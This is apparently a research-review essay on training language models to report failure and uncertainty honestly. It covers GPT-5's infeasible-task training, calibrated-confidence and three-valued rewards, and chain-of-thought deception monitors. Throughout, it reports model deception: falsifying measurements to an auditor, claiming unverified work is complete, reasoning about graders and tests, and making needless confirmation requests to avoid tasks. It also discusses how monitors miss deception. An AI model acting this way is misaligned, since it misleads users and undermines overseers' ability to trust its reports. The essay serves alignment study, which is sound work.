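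Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and gives a confidence c, which earns a reward of 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.43. The developer applies a reporting threshold only after training.

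The confidence score needs a separate reward for correctness. Without one, the model could answer wrongly on purpose, give a confidence of 0 and earn 1, while an honest try earns 0.79. Adding a reward of 2 for a correct answer raises the honest try to 1.39 and leaves deliberate failure at 1. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple added classifier, so they haven't shown that the method would work for confidence stated in words.

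## What has happened when training rewarded honest reports?

While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. GPT-5 then misreported such tasks much less often than o3 had, but it was only slightly better at declining questions that have no answer. Academic researchers have rewarded smaller models for admitting uncertainty, in experiments that isolate the effect of the reward, but nearly all of that work uses short factual or maths questions.

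### GPT-5's training on infeasible tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 names the two sources of deception mentioned earlier, pre-training text and reinforcement learning with fallible graders. It adds that a model may learn to trick such graders to get a high reward, even when its reasoning shows doubt.

OpenAI built the new training tasks around three situations in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. In coding tasks, it added an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or made the task too large to finish. In tasks that needed a tool such as a web browser, it disabled the tool or made it return error codes. In other requests, it removed something essential, such as the image in a question about an image. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

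OpenAI doesn't give the size of the reward or the share of training tasks that were infeasible, so outsiders can't compare its choice with the reporting threshold in the previous section.

The company compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 on four tests.

| Test | What it measures | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
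| Questions about charts, with the images removed | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions | Correct abstentions (recall) | 44% | 53% |

In the coding test, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of 11 types of obstacle.

The gains were largest on the tests that most resembled the training. Deceptive responses fell by 64% on coding, 82% on broken tools and 90% on missing images. The missing-images test is almost a copy of one of OpenAI's training examples. On AbstentionBench, the rate at which the model answered when it should have abstained fell only from 56% to 47%, a relative drop of about 16%. The training seems to have taught the model to report particular obstacles more than it increased its general willingness to say that it can't answer.

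The GPT-5 models also seem to have declined more questions than their predecessors on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web access. GPT-5 got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3, which suggests that GPT-5 declined about 5% of the questions and o3 almost none. The difference was much larger for the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model, which seems to have declined about half of the questions, compared with about 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. Wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%, while right answers fell only from 24% to 22%. OpenAI had also trained the GPT-5 models to make fewer factual errors when they can't browse, so training on infeasible tasks may have had little to do with these results.

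Other differences between the models also complicate the main comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less and changed how it responds to risky requests, and it didn't report results for a copy trained without the infeasible tasks. Training on those tasks most likely explains the gains, because GPT-5 improved a lot in the situations it practised, but we can't tell from the card how much of each gain came from that training.

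All four figures also come from cases where admitting the problem was the right response, so an agent that gave up on every task would score perfectly. The tests therefore can't show whether GPT-5 became more likely to report a false obstacle on a task it could have finished, which is the danger of rewarding reports too much.

### What the monitor found in ordinary use

OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' chains of thought in a large set of conversations that resembled real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with about 2.1% of GPT-5's. Few ordinary conversations contain a planted obstacle, so this drop is better evidence of a general improvement than the results from the tests with broken tools.

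OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. About 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive ones. The 81% figure depends on how many deceptive conversations the set contained. If half were deceptive, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It must wrongly flag a smaller share in ordinary conversations, since it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in total.

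Mistakes by the monitor could easily hide part of the improvement. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest responses from both models and catches 84% of deceptive ones. The true deception rates would then be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a larger fall than in the flagged rates. The monitor would exaggerate the improvement if it missed more of GPT-5's deception because that model wrote less revealing reasoning. This is less likely because OpenAI later found in tests that GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's on average.

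When OpenAI sorted the flagged responses by type, GPT-5 was worse than o3 in only one category. It sometimes omitted citations that its instructions required, often because there were no relevant sources.

### How the definition of deception changes the result

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* shows how much these rates can depend on what a grader counts. One of Apollo's tests gives an agent an impossible software task and checks whether, under pressure, it submits a code change and falsely claims that the work is done. Apollo first measured covert actions, its term for hidden misbehaviour, in 57% of GPT-5's runs. The rate was 2.1% after Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for this test.

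Apollo doesn't describe what the earlier definition included. Readers would conclude from the first figure that GPT-5 usually lies about impossible coding tasks, and from the second that it hardly ever does.

The change also lowers the overall score, because Apollo averages the rate over 24 test environments. If they all count equally, a fall of 55 points in one of them lowers the average by about 2.3 points. After the change, the average was 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, so GPT-5 still deceived about half as often as o3. But changing one definition lowered GPT-5's score by nearly as much as all the other environments combined had contributed to it.

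*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in a test environment with eight tools, nine types of fault and 30 tasks. Language models classified how the agents behaved after a fault, and two of these judges agreed with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the judges only had to compare the agent's answer with the known correct one, kappa rose to 0.91 on the same runs. A reward based on classifying behaviour would therefore be much noisier than one based on checking answers, and an agent could learn the quirks of whichever judge its developer used.

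Apollo also found a test on which GPT-5 was less honest than o3. An agent takes measurements, some of which would get its organisation into trouble, and must report them to an auditor. Given an ordinary goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and o3 in none. When the models were told that nothing except the goal mattered, the rates rose to 21% and 1%, and GPT-5 nearly always repeated the falsehood when the auditor followed up. In one run it invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

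That agent had not failed at its task, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures. It does suggest that rewarding a model for admitting that tools or images are missing doesn't make it honest when an accurate report would defeat its assigned goal. Many failed tasks put an agent in a similar position, especially if its instructions stress that the work must succeed.

### Models that reason about the grader

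Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible could teach it to report its failures, or only to recognise planted traps. GPT-6 Astra's test results raised the second concern earlier. The model would get the same score on OpenAI's tests in either case.

Models often think about how a task might be graded. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring "metagaming", and used another model to look for it in the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found metagaming far more often in some of its tests than in simulations of ordinary use, particularly in the impossible coding tasks in its honesty tests. It suggests treating a test with a lot of metagaming much like one whose questions the model saw during training.

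The pattern is older than GPT-5.6. Apollo found reasoning about grading in 48% of GPT-5's runs, and in 14% the model recognised that someone was testing its honesty or ethics. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI looked for the habit in copies of o3 saved during a training stage that aimed only at capabilities. During that stage, the share of runs in which o3 recognised a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI wasn't training it on such tests.

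On the impossible coding task, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 62.1% of runs at the end of the capabilities stage and 58.3% when OpenAI released it. In one run, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming became steadily more common on another test while the reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI also saw very little successful cheating in the training tasks over this period, so models may start to reason about graders without often exploiting them.

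Some evidence suggests that GPT-5's honesty isn't limited to cases where it suspects a test. Within most of Apollo's environments, there was no clear relationship between whether GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test and how well it behaved. GPT-5 did behave better in runs with such mentions when Apollo pooled all the runs, but this came from differences between the environments. Deception in ChatGPT conversations also fell by more than half between o3 and GPT-5, although OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of responses in a sample of similar conversations. Models may suspect a test without writing it down, so neither finding settles the matter.

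On the test with the false measurements, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of o3's capabilities stage and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. It is hard to tell whether the model became honest or learned to leave out its reasoning about oversight, and OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish the two. OpenAI warns that penalising a model for revealing reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning.

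Honest reasoning doesn't guarantee an honest report. In tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, that it hoped the fault was temporary, or that it planned to be open about it. Its final message then sometimes presented unverified work as complete. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as if the changes had gone through, so a monitor that read only the reasoning missed GPT-5.6 Sol's false reports more often. A reward that depended on the reasoning would have the same flaw, so the grader needs to compare the final message with what happened.

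### Asking instead of doing

An agent can also avoid the risk of failing by asking a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds two behaviours to the types of deception it tracks in simulated user conversations. They are requesting confirmation that the model doesn't need and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. OpenAI had found both in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

The GPT-5.6 card treats needless confirmation requests as a way of avoiding a task. It counts a request as needless if the agent could already act and no policy or ambiguity in the instructions requires it to ask. The card also tests for promises of future work, such as an agent saying it will keep monitoring something after the conversation when it has no way to do so.

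Neither behaviour requires a false claim that a task is finished, so a reward aimed only at such claims would not discourage either, and might encourage both. Suppose a success earns 1, a failed attempt earns −1, and a run that ends with a question earns 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The same threshold applies to an honest report that earns 0, but an agent that asks a question doesn't have to admit that it can't do the task.

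OpenAI hasn't said that rewarding honest reports caused the needless requests in GPT-5.1. The habit could equally come from OpenAI deliberately training models to ask before risky actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 on general confirmations and 0.98 on financial transactions in tests of whether it asks when it should. Penalising every question would discourage these necessary confirmations too, so the grader has to judge whether each question was necessary.

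### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and an admission, a model can say how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. Their reward is

y − (y − c)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. This is close to the rule that Che and colleagues proposed, but the confidence is part of the model's written output, so a user can read it.

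If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence c equals p. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the stated confidence is 0.3, and −0.27 if it is 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more on average.

The advantage of trying is small on hard tasks, though. With an effort penalty of 0.02, the model would get more reward by giving up whenever its chance of success was below about 14%, compared with 2% under the plain outcome reward. The researchers didn't use an effort penalty, but such a penalty matters for agents, whose attempts can be long and expensive.

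The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which need facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed, much as in OpenAI's missing-input tasks. The table compares the starting model with copies trained on the outcome reward alone and on the combined reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

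| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on the training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The outcome-trained model was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming complete certainty about every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the combined reward, accuracy was almost the same, but the stated confidence became informative.

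In a similar experiment on maths, calibration error was 0.26 with the outcome reward and 0.10 with the combined one, while accuracy was almost the same (72.9% and 72.7%). Showing the model examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning improved calibration a little more, but reduced accuracy on other kinds of question to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training.

The reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did. When Damani and colleagues asked the outcome-trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. OpenAI's comparison of two commercial models couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the instructions, as this experiment does.

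MIT News' April 2026 article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, emphasises that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The table supports this for the six question sets other than the training task. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right, though its confidence remained uninformative. The article's headline figure, a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, also applies to the training task. On the other question sets, the combined reward cut the error by a little over half compared with ordinary training, and Damani and colleagues accept that the remaining error is often high. The model could still be very confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

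### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* uses a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Such rewards can push a model into refusing everything, as the previous section described, but this didn't happen in the paper's main experiments.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents that might contain the answer. A comparison model got −1 for declining, the same as for a wrong answer. Two other versions got −0.5 and +0.5 for declining. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, and declined the rest.

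| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The top row clearly shows outcome training removing admissions of ignorance. The model declined about 8% of questions before training and almost none afterwards.

In *TruthRL*, raising the reward for declining to answer from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points and right answers by less than 4. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by less than 4 points and right answers by 6. *TruthRL* concludes that 0 is the best setting, but its main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average reward under that setting. The best reward depends on how much the user values an admission of not knowing. If a user valued "I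 don't know" at half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2.

The drop in right answers was larger when the researchers tested the same models on three other question sets without retraining them. Averaged over all four sets, scoring a declined question 0 instead of −1 in training lowered wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. For one Qwen model, right answers fell by about 10 percentage points.

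Most of the extra refusals were reasonable. On hard questions that almost none of the methods answered correctly, the three-valued model declined 84.5% and was wrong on the rest, while the model with the ordinary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. On school maths, which it hadn't trained on, the three-valued model declined only 2.7% of problems and was slightly more accurate than before training. A model that learned to say "I don't know" by imitating examples declined 91.3% of the same maths problems.

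The researchers also tried giving full credit for declining questions that the starting model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the list of these questions went out of date as the model learned.

### From answering questions to doing tasks

These experiments show that a reward can preserve or restore admissions of uncertainty in small models with a modest loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about agents, partly because question sets come with answer keys. An agent's grader may pass work that the user would reject, and a reward for honesty that relies on that grader will be wrong in the same cases.

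Using the remembered exchange rates had a 0.3 chance of passing the tests. With the three-valued reward, this workaround earns an average of −0.4 and an honest report earns 0, so reporting is better. With the confidence reward, the workaround earns an average of 0.09 if the agent states a confidence of 0.3, and stopping with a confidence of 0 earns nothing. The workaround is therefore still the better choice, though by much less than under the outcome reward. If the workaround always passed, it would earn the full 1 under both schemes. The agent would even be well calibrated, because it would have learned to predict the grader's verdict rather than whether the user got today's rates.

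An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by rerunning a test or opening the file before it reports, whereas a model answering a factual question from memory can only estimate whether it is right. Both schemes give the agent a reason to check, because better information helps it decide what to claim. However, none of these question-answering experiments measured whether training made a model check more.

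The closest test of such rewards on agents is Zhang and colleagues' work on models that search Wikipedia. When they varied the credit for declining to answer according to the question, the share of attempted answers that were right rose by up to 10.3 percentage points compared with models that never abstained, while accuracy fell slightly. Their own combined measure of ability and reliability rose by only 2.9%. These agents use tools over several steps but end with a short answer that a program can compare with the correct one. A coding agent's final message, by contrast, describes many actions, some of which may have failed.

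Changing a model's harness, the software that runs it and manages its tools, can also make it stop more honestly without further training. Luo and colleagues repeatedly revised a harness in response to failures on earlier tasks. On new tasks, agents correctly recognised 83.3% of infeasible ones, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of feasible ones, up from 68.3%. Some of a model's apparent reluctance to stop may therefore come from its harness. The gain on feasible tasks also shows that agents can stop more honestly without completing less work, at least when the starting harness is poor.

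*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) counted how often agents, once a tool had failed, gave a value they didn't have or made up an excuse for not giving one. They did so between 10% and 25% of the time, with the exact figure varying from prompt to prompt. Almost everything turned on whether the tool's response made the failure explicit. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. The study also checked the prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, and none specified what to do when a tool fails.

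OpenAI's training tasks used disabled tools and tools that returned error codes, both of which are relatively easy to notice. It would be much harder to notice that a server had returned yesterday's exchange rates with a normal status message. The agent would have to check the date on the file, and rewarding it for admitting obvious faults gives it little practice at that.
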